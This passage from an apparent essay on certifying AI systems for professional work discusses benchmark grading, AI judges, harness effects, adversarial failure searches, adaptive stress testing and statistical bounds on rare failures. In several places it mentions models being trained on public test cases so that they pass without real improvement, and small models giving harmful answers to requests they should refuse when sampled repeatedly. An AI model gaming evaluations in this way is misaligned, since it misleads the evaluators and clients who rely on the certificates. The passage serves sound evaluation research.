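Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. Finley and colleagues point out that an attempt at the fund task could find the $25.7 million error but wrongly let the reports go out after someone had confirmed the currency and before anyone had corrected the price. That attempt would miss one criterion in 20 and pass at a 95% threshold.

A better rule is to have practitioners mark the critical criteria in advance, require the system to meet all of them, and set an ordinary passing score for the rest. If eight of the 48 criteria are critical and the system has an independent 0.98 probability of meeting each, it will meet all eight 85% of the time. The critical criteria should cover harmful conduct as well as wrong answers. Of the ShellBench attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still broke a safety criterion. The safety criteria cover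 conduct such as revealing private information in an email.

### Would a human professional pass?

Finley and colleagues report no attempts by people on DAYJOB, so the best system's 24.7% can't be compared with human performance. Their reviewers checked that each task was solvable, which is much weaker than showing that a typical clinician would meet all 48 criteria on the first try without asking anyone a question. The best system would be nearly equal to clinicians if they pass 30% of the time under this rule, but far below them if they pass 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, even a person who meets each criterion with probability 0.99 would pass only 62% of the time.

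GDPval includes human work, but graders compare it directly with the AI's work rather than scoring each against a checklist. Epoch judges the AI's work by the standard it expects of its employees, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. But managers also send back many human first drafts, so the fair comparison is between AI and human first drafts, or between final versions after the same amount of feedback.

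Cost is the main obstacle to having professionals attempt the same tasks as the AI. The healthcare tasks would take a professional an estimated average of 13.6 hours each, so one attempt at all 50 would take about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks. That is expensive for a research paper but modest for a certificate that covers every copy of a system. The evaluator could divide the tasks among several dozen recently licensed professionals, give them the same files and restrictions as the AI, and have graders mark all the work without knowing who produced it. The evaluator could then base the passing score on the results of the weakest professionals whose supervisors still consider them competent, which would involve less guesswork than the Angoff method.

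Fifty tasks is also a small sample. If a system passes about a quarter of them, the margin of error could be as much as 12 percentage points. Repeating each task five times reduces the effect of chance on each task's result, but not the effect of which tasks the evaluator happened to choose.

### One attempt or several

Repeating tasks shows how consistent a system is. Koc and colleagues ran each task three times in every configuration. GPT-6 Astra, the leader, passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least once in 75.1% of the groups of three and all three times in 48.8%. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. Astra evidently passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time, so retrying a failed task often won't help.

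The right figure for the certificate depends on the user. Someone who can recognise good work may benefit from getting three attempts and keeping the best, but a patient who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one has to rely on the first. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, reports a stricter figure, the share of tasks that a system passes in all eight of its attempts. A system with a 90% chance of passing on each independent attempt would pass all eight only 43% of the time.

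### When graders disagree

Pairs of GDPval's human graders agreed 71% of the time. To see what this implies, ignore ties and suppose that each comparison has a right answer, which each grader finds independently with probability *a*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71, which gives *a* ≈ 0.82

Errors of this size pull every score towards 50%. A system whose work is better in 10% of cases would appear to win 24%, and one whose work is better in 90% would appear to win only 76%. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would raise the accuracy from 82% to about 92%. But some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, since two good lawyers can prefer different drafts, and extra graders won't remove that.

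The graders may not have been fully blind either. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with strong feelings about AI could have used these clues to favor or penalize the AI's work.

### AI judges

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most of these tests use an AI judge. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Under the simple model above, the automated grader is right about 75% of the time and a person about 82%, so the automated grader makes roughly 40% more errors. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

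Average agreement between AI and human graders can also hide the errors that matter most. The AI grader in the Polish experiment gave 85 out of 100 to a judgment that the official examiners marked at 8. Fluent legal prose presumably raised the AI grader's score, but an incompetent system can produce that too.

Breaking the work into short true-or-false criteria seems to help. In ShellBench, the judge agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 sampled criteria. The annotators upheld 186 of its 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails, so it was more often too harsh than too lenient. On safety criteria they upheld 10 of 17 fails, though that is a tiny sample.

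A harsh judge is a particular problem when a system has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, flawless work graded on 48 criteria will pass only 62% of the time. In DAYJOB, Claude Opus 5.5 missed exactly one criterion in about 13% of its healthcare attempts. If a fifth of those verdicts were wrong, as in ShellBench, correcting them would raise its pass rate from 24.7% to about 27%. That change is small, but it could decide the result for a system near the passing score. People should review every attempt that fails by one or two criteria, along with a random sample of passes.

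Finley and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer as the winning model, as their judge and don't report any comparison of its grades with those of human graders. ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also a candidate and came third. Neither paper contains evidence of favouritism, but a licensing board would not let a candidate mark the exam. A simple check for bias is to have another developer's model grade the same work.

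### Mistakes in the tests

Sometimes a test marks a correct solution as wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If all the broken tasks reject correct solutions, a system that solves 90% of the sound tasks will score only 63%. Other broken tasks accept incorrect solutions, which inflates scores, so an evaluator can't simply add a correction to the total.

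Epoch AI now reviews other organisations' benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced the reviews in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Mantell and Stewart describe a batch of eight benchmarks, of which Epoch rated one Verified and three Flawed. It lacked the information to judge the other four.

Papers on agent benchmarks often leave out details of how the tests were run. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or fully specified the software environment. Without that specification, an outsider can't rerun the test to find out whether the model caused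 a failure. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and in one pass, so another reader might differ on details.

An evaluator can catch many faulty tasks by having practitioners review the tasks that every strong system fails and those on which weak systems outscore strong ones. The practitioners should also review some tasks that every system passes, because developers have little reason to complain about errors that raise their systems' scores.

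### The setup is part of the candidate

A model works through a harness, the software that lets it read files, run programs and take other actions. Changing the harness can change the result considerably. ShellBench tested 18 models in the same five harnesses. A typical model scored 8.3 percentage points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Among the five strongest models, the choice of harness made a slightly larger difference (9.6 points) than the choice of model (7.9 points). GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 65.3% to 61.0% in a harness called Pi, but lost by 55.4% to 63.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

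The setup can have a much larger effect on other kinds of task. Buntz (2026) reports in *Research & Development World* that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. These games are very different from professional work, but a model that loses its earlier reasoning would presumably struggle with a long audit too.

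Instructions also affect the results. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and to look at its documents as images before submitting them. It did so in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. The model itself had not changed, so the first result had understated what a competent operator could get from it.

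Limits on time or steps can favour one system over another. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GDPval tasks, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. A cap of 40 turns would cut off much of Claude Fable 5.1's work but barely affect GPT-6 Astra's. If clients will use the candidate system without such a cap, the test should not impose one.

Most developers also let users choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning, and more effort costs more. In ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest tested effort setting and 66.4% at its highest. An evaluator should therefore test and certify the complete configuration that clients will use, including the model version, harness, instructions, tools and effort setting. If the developer also sells a cheaper setting for the same work, that setting needs its own test.

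## Searching for failures on purpose

Even a well-graded test of the right configuration can reveal a failure only if it includes a case that triggers it. Suppose that one request in a thousand contains a particular complication, such as a dose written in an unusual unit, and that a system gets 20% of those requests wrong. This causes 200 failures per million requests. An evaluator who tests 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about an 18% chance of seeing the failure even once, and needs about 15,000 for a 95% chance. An evaluator who suspects that unusual units cause errors and writes cases containing them needs only 14 of them for the same 95% chance.

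Random samples are still the natural way to measure how often a system fails overall. But they are bad at finding rare errors, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Rare errors matter because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes, a model often receives orders of magnitude more requests in use than in testing.

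Adversarial search helps to fill this gap. The evaluator looks for honest requests that a competent professional would handle well but the system handles poorly. In AI safety, by contrast, "adversarial search" usually refers to looking for ways around a model's safeguards.

### Cases that practitioners invent

Practitioners know where beginners go wrong, so they are a good source of difficult cases. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that exploit the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. In one, a patient on blood thinners is drowsy, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain, but this patient was born without a brain. Other questions offer a tempting treatment when the right choice is to ask for more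 information, or give a test result just past the usual cut-off for a patient to whom that cut-off doesn't apply. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable for a new medical graduate, so a wrong answer is more likely to reflect inflexible thinking than missing specialist knowledge.

Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model tested, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring a patient's blood pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff that does not exist.

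Shidara, Prem and colleagues later gave the questions to newer models (*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, 2026). Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, and GPT-5.1 no longer got the blood pressure question wrong. The original questions were public by then, so some of the improvement could come from training on them. Either way, evaluators can't keep using the same trick questions and need practitioners to write new ones.

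### Changing one detail

Another method starts with an ordinary case and alters it slightly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 cases based on real questions that physicians sent to specialists. For each case, specialists looked at 20 possible alterations, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history, and picked ten that should not affect the recommendations. Every model did worse on the resulting 1,000 variants.

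Some small changes *should* alter the answer. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first patient's story but replaces the decisive evidence, so the correct diagnosis is different. Even leading models of 2025 often diagnosed the first case correctly and then repeated that diagnosis for the second. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptoms.

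Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid. Invalid pairs are probably more common among the apparent failures, because a model that responds sensibly to a badly written case may get marked wrong. Practitioners should therefore review the failures as well as a random sample of cases.

An evaluator needs both harmless changes, which should leave the system's answer the same, and traps, which should change it. A system that ignores every change would pass a test made only of harmless ones, and a system that changes its answer after any small edit could do well on a test made only of traps.

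Levy and Perl's certification framework makes small random changes to each input, within a declared range, and uses the results to estimate the probability of failure in that range. This method suits camera noise or typing errors, but a random change will seldom alter the one symptom that distinguishes two diseases.

### False premises, missing facts and combinations

People who ask for help often misunderstand their own problem. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on diagnostic cases that came with misleading reasoning from a clinician. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone, and the worst affected model lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first, but 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Good advice from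 an expert helped all 21 models, so a system that ignored clinicians would lose that benefit.

Written records can also mislead. In one of DAYJOB's finance tasks, Finley and colleagues include a bank memo that gives a borrowing rate of 3.25%. A later chat message from the chief financial officer, which appears only as a screenshot, raises the rate to 5.25%. A system that relies on the memo could do the calculation correctly but use the wrong rate.

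An evaluator can test how a system responds to missing information by taking a case it handles well, removing the deciding fact, and checking whether the system asks for it. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that most medical benchmarks can't test this, because the correct answer is always among the options. The evaluator should also include complete cases, or a system could pass by always asking for more information.

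Some failures appear only when several complications coincide. A system might adjust a dose correctly for kidney disease or for a drug interaction, but get it wrong for a patient with both. Twenty possible complications produce more than a million combinations, which is far too many to test. But they produce only 190 pairs, and since a case with three complications covers three pairs, about 70 cases can cover them all. Practitioners would have to remove impossible pairs, such as being pregnant and being 80 years old.

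### Software that runs the search

Software can try far more alterations than a panel of physicians. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested 16 models as follows:

1. The model answers ordinary questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers keep 100 that it gets right.
2. An attacking program, itself built on a language model, alters each question with one of six tools. It can, for example, add a distracting story, plant a misleading hint, insert a physiologically impossible value or ask which option is *not* correct.
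3. The program checks the new answer. If it is still right, the program reads the conversation so far and chooses another alteration or a combination of them.
4. The attack ends when the model gets the question wrong or after five rounds.

For the median model, 94% of previously correct answers became wrong. The most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%. Pan and colleagues then attacked the six best models on 192 open-ended health questions, and 76% of the attacks succeeded on average.

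These figures suggest near-total incompetence partly because the attacker had up to five chances. If each round had an independent 43% chance of success, the attacker would succeed against 94% of answers within five rounds. Some of the alterations also have little to do with practice. Inverting the question was the most effective alteration on the exam questions, succeeding 60% of the time on average, but patients rarely ask which of five treatments they should not have. Distracting stories and data-entry errors are much more realistic. Before counting failures, practitioners should discard any case that no client would bring.

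Software can also play the client. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 patients with alcohol use disorder and ran 369 therapy sessions between them and six AI systems. The simulation tracked each patient's state of mind, including hopelessness, on a five-point scale throughout the conversations. Some of the AI therapists endorsed patients' delusions or failed to defuse a risk of suicide. A test of single questions would miss harm that builds up over several sessions.

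However, the patients were also language models, which may not react as real people do. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that even assessments with human actors have never been shown to predict harm from treatment. An evaluator should treat failures found this way as leads for clinicians to check.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search program rewarded only for causing failures will often find absurd ones. In a driving simulator, for example, it can always make an oncoming car swerve into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing, a method from aviation, instead looks for the *most likely* sequence of events that leads to a failure.

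Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Their program controlled the chance events in a simulated encounter between aircraft, such as when a pilot turned or climbed. It scored each encounter roughly like this:

*score* = *bonus for a near-collision, or minus the miss distance* + *sum of* log *p*

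Here *p* is the probability of each chance event. Its logarithm becomes more negative as the event becomes less likely, so the program scores lower when it relies on unlikely events. The program uses the miss distance to tell whether it is getting closer to a failure. Over many simulated encounters, it learns which events to try next.

Adaptive stress testing found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation found none in the same computing time. Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude before the pilots had reacted to the first warning. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving, using a newer learning algorithm that found failures that were more likely to occur and needed less computation.

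Lee and colleagues could calculate *p* because they had a statistical model of air traffic based on radar data. Nobody has an equally good model of what clients tell their lawyers. An evaluator could instead ask practitioners how often they would expect to see each generated case, and have the search favour cases that are both plausible and dangerous.

### Errors of omission

A search can only find failures that its scoring recognises, and a failure may be something the system left out. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions that a physician might take in their 100 cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 counts as a severe error, and so does failing to recommend one rated 9.

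Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. More than 80% of these errors were omissions, so a test that checked only whether the advice given was correct would have missed most of them. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

The strict automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which some physicians might not have thought they were being asked about. The true rate of dangerous omissions is probably lower than the measured rate, but a physician who follows an incomplete plan has no obvious way to tell that something is missing.

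### From found failures to a failure rate

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure happens, which is the basic problem with all these searches. For example, the search on ACAS X produced near-collisions in 18% of encounters, but a later prototype had them in only about 0.017% of nearly six million randomly simulated encounters, a rate about a thousand times lower.

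To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate for each type of case by that type's share of real work. The figures in the table are invented and based on 100 test cases of each type.

| Type of case | Share of real cases | Failure rate in testing | Failures per million real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose in an unusual unit | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| Another clinician suggests the wrong diagnosis | 2% | 5% | 1,000 |
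| Blood pressure reading from an impossible site | 0.001% | 90% | 9 |

The system fails 115 of the 300 tests, or 38%, but these failures would affect only about 0.12% of real cases. The blood pressure error is the most embarrassing, but the wrong diagnosis matters more because it would cause more than a hundred times as many failures in real cases.

This calculation assumes that the types don't overlap and that the test cases are typical of their type. If software has refined the dosing cases until the system failed, 20% is too high. The safest approach is to use the search to find a type of failure, then write new cases of that type without trying to make them especially hard, and measure the failure rate on those.

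When the evaluator knows how likely the search was to choose each case, it is possible to reweight individual failures:

*estimated failure rate* = (1/*n*) × *sum over failures of* (*p*/*q*)

Here, *n* is the number of tests, *p* is the probability of the case in real use, and *q* is its probability in the search. Dosing cases make up a third of the tests but 0.1% of real work, so each dosing failure counts as 0.001 / 0.333 = 0.003 of a failure. Twenty dosing failures in 300 tests give a rate of 20 × 0.003 / 300 = 0.02%, as before.

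*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same weighting to responses from a model altered to fail more often, and identifies two weaknesses. The estimate is unstable when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it can miss real failures that the search rarely produces. Searches that adapt as they go, like the one by Pan and colleagues, have the further problem that their *q* is unknown.

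### Would a professional fail too?

Human professionals also make mistakes on cases designed to cause them. On each of 20 of Kim and colleagues' 100 questions, most of the five physicians answered incorrectly. The five best models tested by Shidara and colleagues reliably answered 55% to 70% of those 20 questions correctly. An evaluator who tested only the models would have seen many failures without learning that physicians did about as badly.

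Human professionals should therefore attempt the same cases under the same conditions. Five physicians are too few for a certificate, since the 95% confidence interval for their average ran from 55% to 75%. Larger groups are feasible, as Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians for their consultation cases. Those cases were not designed to make either physicians or models fail, and the study found that even physicians with AI assistance scored below the leading models working alone.

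The evaluator's choice of cases can also make the comparison unfair. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes 319 medical questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 had answered 80% of them incorrectly. Comparing that model with physicians on those questions would be pointless, because the selection fixed its score in advance.

Lee and colleagues used a fairer design to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They searched for encounters in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, then used the same budget to search for encounters in which only TCAS had one. The first search found 28 near-collisions and the second found 39, which agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer. An evaluator could compare an AI system with a group of professionals in the same way, by asking one team to write cases that only the system fails and another to write cases that only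 the professionals fail.

Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* why a search for failures is of little use if it defeats competent and incompetent systems alike. Suppose a search defeats 90% of systems that are below the standard and 10% of those that meet it. If a system survives, the odds that it is below the standard fall to a ninth of what they were. If the search instead defeats 85% of the systems that meet the standard, those odds fall by only a third. If it defeats 90% of both groups, survival is no evidence either way. The attack success rate alone doesn't show how often the search defeats competent systems, so an evaluator should also try it on systems or people already known to be competent.

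The main reply to the fairness objection is that equal numbers of errors may not be equally dangerous. Colleagues have learned to look for the mistakes that people tend to make, whereas an AI system's mistakes may be stranger and harder to notice. Suppose a system errs in 2% of cases and colleagues catch half of its errors, while professionals err in 3% and colleagues catch 80%. Errors then reach 1% of the system's clients but only 0.6% of the professionals' clients.

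The evidence for this reply is mixed. Strange errors can be easy to notice, and any nurse would question the use of a blood pressure cuff on the forehead. But one clinician who reviewed GPT-4's answers for *FindTheFlaws* agreed with 57.6% of them at first, and still agreed with 45.6% after a warning that the model got only 20% of such questions right. Plausible errors do get past reviewers, but the experiment didn't compare them with human errors. An evaluator could settle the question for a particular system by mixing its errors with human ones, hiding who made them, and measuring how many of each kind colleagues catch.

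### Running the search

The number of failures found depends on how hard the testers look. In the ACAS X study, the search found more near-collisions as its computing time increased. The evaluator should therefore set the search budget in advance and give every candidate the same amount. The budget should cover expert hours, the number of cases and the rounds per case. The evaluator should also reserve part of it for measuring how often each newly discovered failure occurs.

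Developers are useful advisers because they know their systems' weaknesses, but they have a reason not to search thoroughly. The people who run the search should be independent of the developer and keep some of their cases and methods secret. Pan and colleagues warn that developers could tune their models to resist a published list of attacks. Wu and colleagues showed that a private set of cases can expose this kind of tuning. They trained two models to memorise the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. It also makes sense to use attacking software from several developers, since models from the same developer may share blind spots.

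Someone then has to grade the failures by severity, preferably without knowing whether a person or a system made them. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a level. That rule keeps one alarmist physician from dominating the results, but it may be too lenient for a licence, since it is already worrying if two of the three expect severe harm. *IatroBench* (2026) also takes urgency into account when grading omissions, so failing to send an emergency patient to hospital counts for more than failing to provide something harmless.

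Testers also need a rule for when to stop. One option is to stop after a long run of cases without a new type of failure. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) derives a bound for a similar problem, in which an organisation keeps discovering considerations that its rules left out. If *T* cases in a row reveal nothing new, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next case will do so is at most

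1 − 0.05^(1/*T*) ≈ 3/*T*

After 300 such cases, the chance is at most about 1%. This bound holds only if the cases are independent and come from a stable source, so it doesn't apply when software bases each case on the last. Testers could finish with a run of independently written cases and apply the bound to those. Failures must also be reported honestly, since a falling rate of discovery may just mean that people have stopped reporting them. Even then, the bound applies only to further searching of the same kind and doesn't estimate how many failures remain in real use.

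### Retesting after a fix

Once developers learn which cases their system failed, they can easily train it to pass those cases without fixing the underlying weakness, so passing them is weak evidence that the fix worked. The original cases are still worth rerunning, and *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) recommends turning discovered failures into tests that evaluators repeat on every new version, so that an old error can't return unnoticed.

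Better evidence comes from new cases of the same type, written after the fix and hidden from the developer. If the system confused two insulin dosage units, the new cases should involve other drugs and units. Some should also check for overcorrection, because a system trained to question unusual doses may start to reject correct ones.

The retest needs many more cases than it took to find the problem. Fourteen cases are usually enough to reveal a 20% failure rate, but the evaluator needs 149 with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 2%. Levy and Perl add that the retest should use the same published failure limit and range of inputs as the original test, so that nobody can relax the standard after a bad result.

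A fix can also cause new failures elsewhere. The evaluator can look for these with the two-way search that Lee and colleagues used, treating the old version as the baseline and searching for cases that it gets right and the new version gets wrong.

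## Estimating the failures that testing missed

Clients will meet some failures that nobody found during the evaluator's search. The evaluator can often estimate an upper limit on how frequently these missed failures will occur. The estimate requires a random sample of the work the system will do, because a search aimed at weak points distorts the frequencies.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the system handles all *n* cases in the sample correctly. If it fails in a share *f* of all cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *f* at which that chance drops to 5%:

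(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *f*, the logarithm of 1 − *f* is about −*f*. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and the stopping rule for searches uses the same formula. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A hundred clean cases rule out only rates above 3%.

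A 95% limit of 1 in 1,000 means that a system with that failure rate would get through 3,000 cases without a failure only 5% of the time. The probability that a system with a clean record has a lower failure rate than 1 in 1,000 is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand.

Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If none of 300 participants has a side effect, the limit is 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million. A certificate should therefore present the figure as a limit, never as an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, since a trial may well record no cases of a side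 effect if participants are never asked about it.

Requiring zero failures can reject good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 cases has half the failure rate allowed by the 1-in-1,000 limit, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 cases. The evaluator can avoid many of these false fails by testing more cases and allowing a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit on the failure rate for such records. If the system fails *k* times, the upper limit is the failure rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of failing *k* or fewer times. When *k* = 0, this is the rule of three.

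| Failures allowed | Cases needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system failing once in 2,000 cases passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before testing starts. Otherwise, they could stop when the results make the system look best. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit. For 10 failures in 10,000 cases, this interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

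### Types of failure that never appear

The same arithmetic gives the chance of missing a particular type of failure. If a type occurs in a share *f* of cases, a sample of *n* cases misses it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a type that occurs once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. If a system has 50 such types, the test will miss about 18 of them. If the developer fixes the 32 that appeared, the other 18 will still cause failures in about 1.8% of cases, assuming they don't overlap.

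Testing longer helps, but with diminishing returns, because the common failures turn up first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from debugging a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

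### Good–Turing estimates

In practice nobody knows how many types of failure a system has or how common each one is. Alan Turing found a way around a similar problem while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Let *s* be the number of failure types that appeared exactly once in *n* random cases. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will reveal a new type is

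*s*/*n*

To see why, imagine setting aside each case in turn and checking whether it shows a type of failure that appears nowhere else in the sample. Exactly *s* of the *n* cases do. So if 2,000 cases produce six types of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next case will show a new type is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Of the 50 types above, about 18 on average would appear exactly once in 1,000 cases, so the formula gives an estimate of 1.8%, which is the true figure.

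*STADS* (2018) brought the estimate into software testing as a way to decide when to stop running automatically generated inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply it to the decision to release a product. They point out that the formula estimates the chance that a user will hit something new only when the inputs are a sample of real use; with generated inputs, it estimates the chance that the generator will. The failures from an adversarial search therefore can't go into the formula.

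The estimate *s*/*n* is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation of software with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 50 observations averaged 8.1%, and the true chance of meeting an unseen bug averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 57% of samples. A certificate that gave *s*/*n* as the limit would be wrong almost half the time in that situation, so the evaluator needs to add a margin for sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n*. For 2,000 cases, this is a typical error of about 1.7 percentage points, though the error is usually much smaller when failures are rare.

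If no type of failure appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic after a short test. The rule of three is safer in that case. The estimate also depends on how graders sort failures into types. If 2,000 cases produce 30 failures, the estimate is 1.5% when a grader treats each failure as a separate type, but zero when a grader groups them all as "careless mistakes". The evaluator should write the sorting rules before seeing any failures.

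In long tasks, an early error can hide later ones. If a system misreads the first document in 5% of audits, evaluators learn little about how it would have finished those audits. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate covers hidden defects, because no more users can reach a hidden defect than reach the one hiding it. But they offer the estimate only for the current version. Once the developer fixes the early error, the system will reach work it has never been tested on, so the evaluator has to sample again.

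### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An evaluator can do something similar with two test teams that work separately. If the teams find *a* and *b* types of failure, and *m* types appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *ab*/*m*

Suppose one team finds 30 types of failure and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together the teams have found 42, so about 18 remain.

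The reasoning is that the second team found 12 of the first team's 30 types, or 40%, so its 24 types are probably about 40% of the total. This holds only if the second team is as likely to find a type the first team missed as one it found. That is doubtful, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 100 types of failure, and each team has a 75% chance of finding each of 40 easy types and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. Each team will find about 36 types, with about 23 in common, so the estimated total is about 56. The evaluator would conclude that about seven types remain undiscovered, when the true number is about 51.

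This bias is dangerous because it makes the estimate of missed failures too low. Making the teams as different as possible, for example by pairing practitioners with an automated search, should reduce it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe a version based on users' reports, whose inventors conceded that it can't account for defects that go unreported because they seldom occur. The method also estimates the number of types of failure rather than their frequency, and ten obscure failures may matter less than one common one. It is probably most useful as a warning. If two competent teams produce lists with almost nothing in common, the search is far from finished.

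### Forecasting from near misses

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a model that answers correctly once may fail on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

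*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses these hidden probabilities to predict failures in much larger numbers of requests:

1. Estimate, for each test request, the probability *p* that the model will give a bad answer.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the points will lie roughly on a straight line.
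4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose that the worst request in 100 has a 0.1% (10⁻³) chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% (10⁻²) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have about a 5% chance of a bad answer, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

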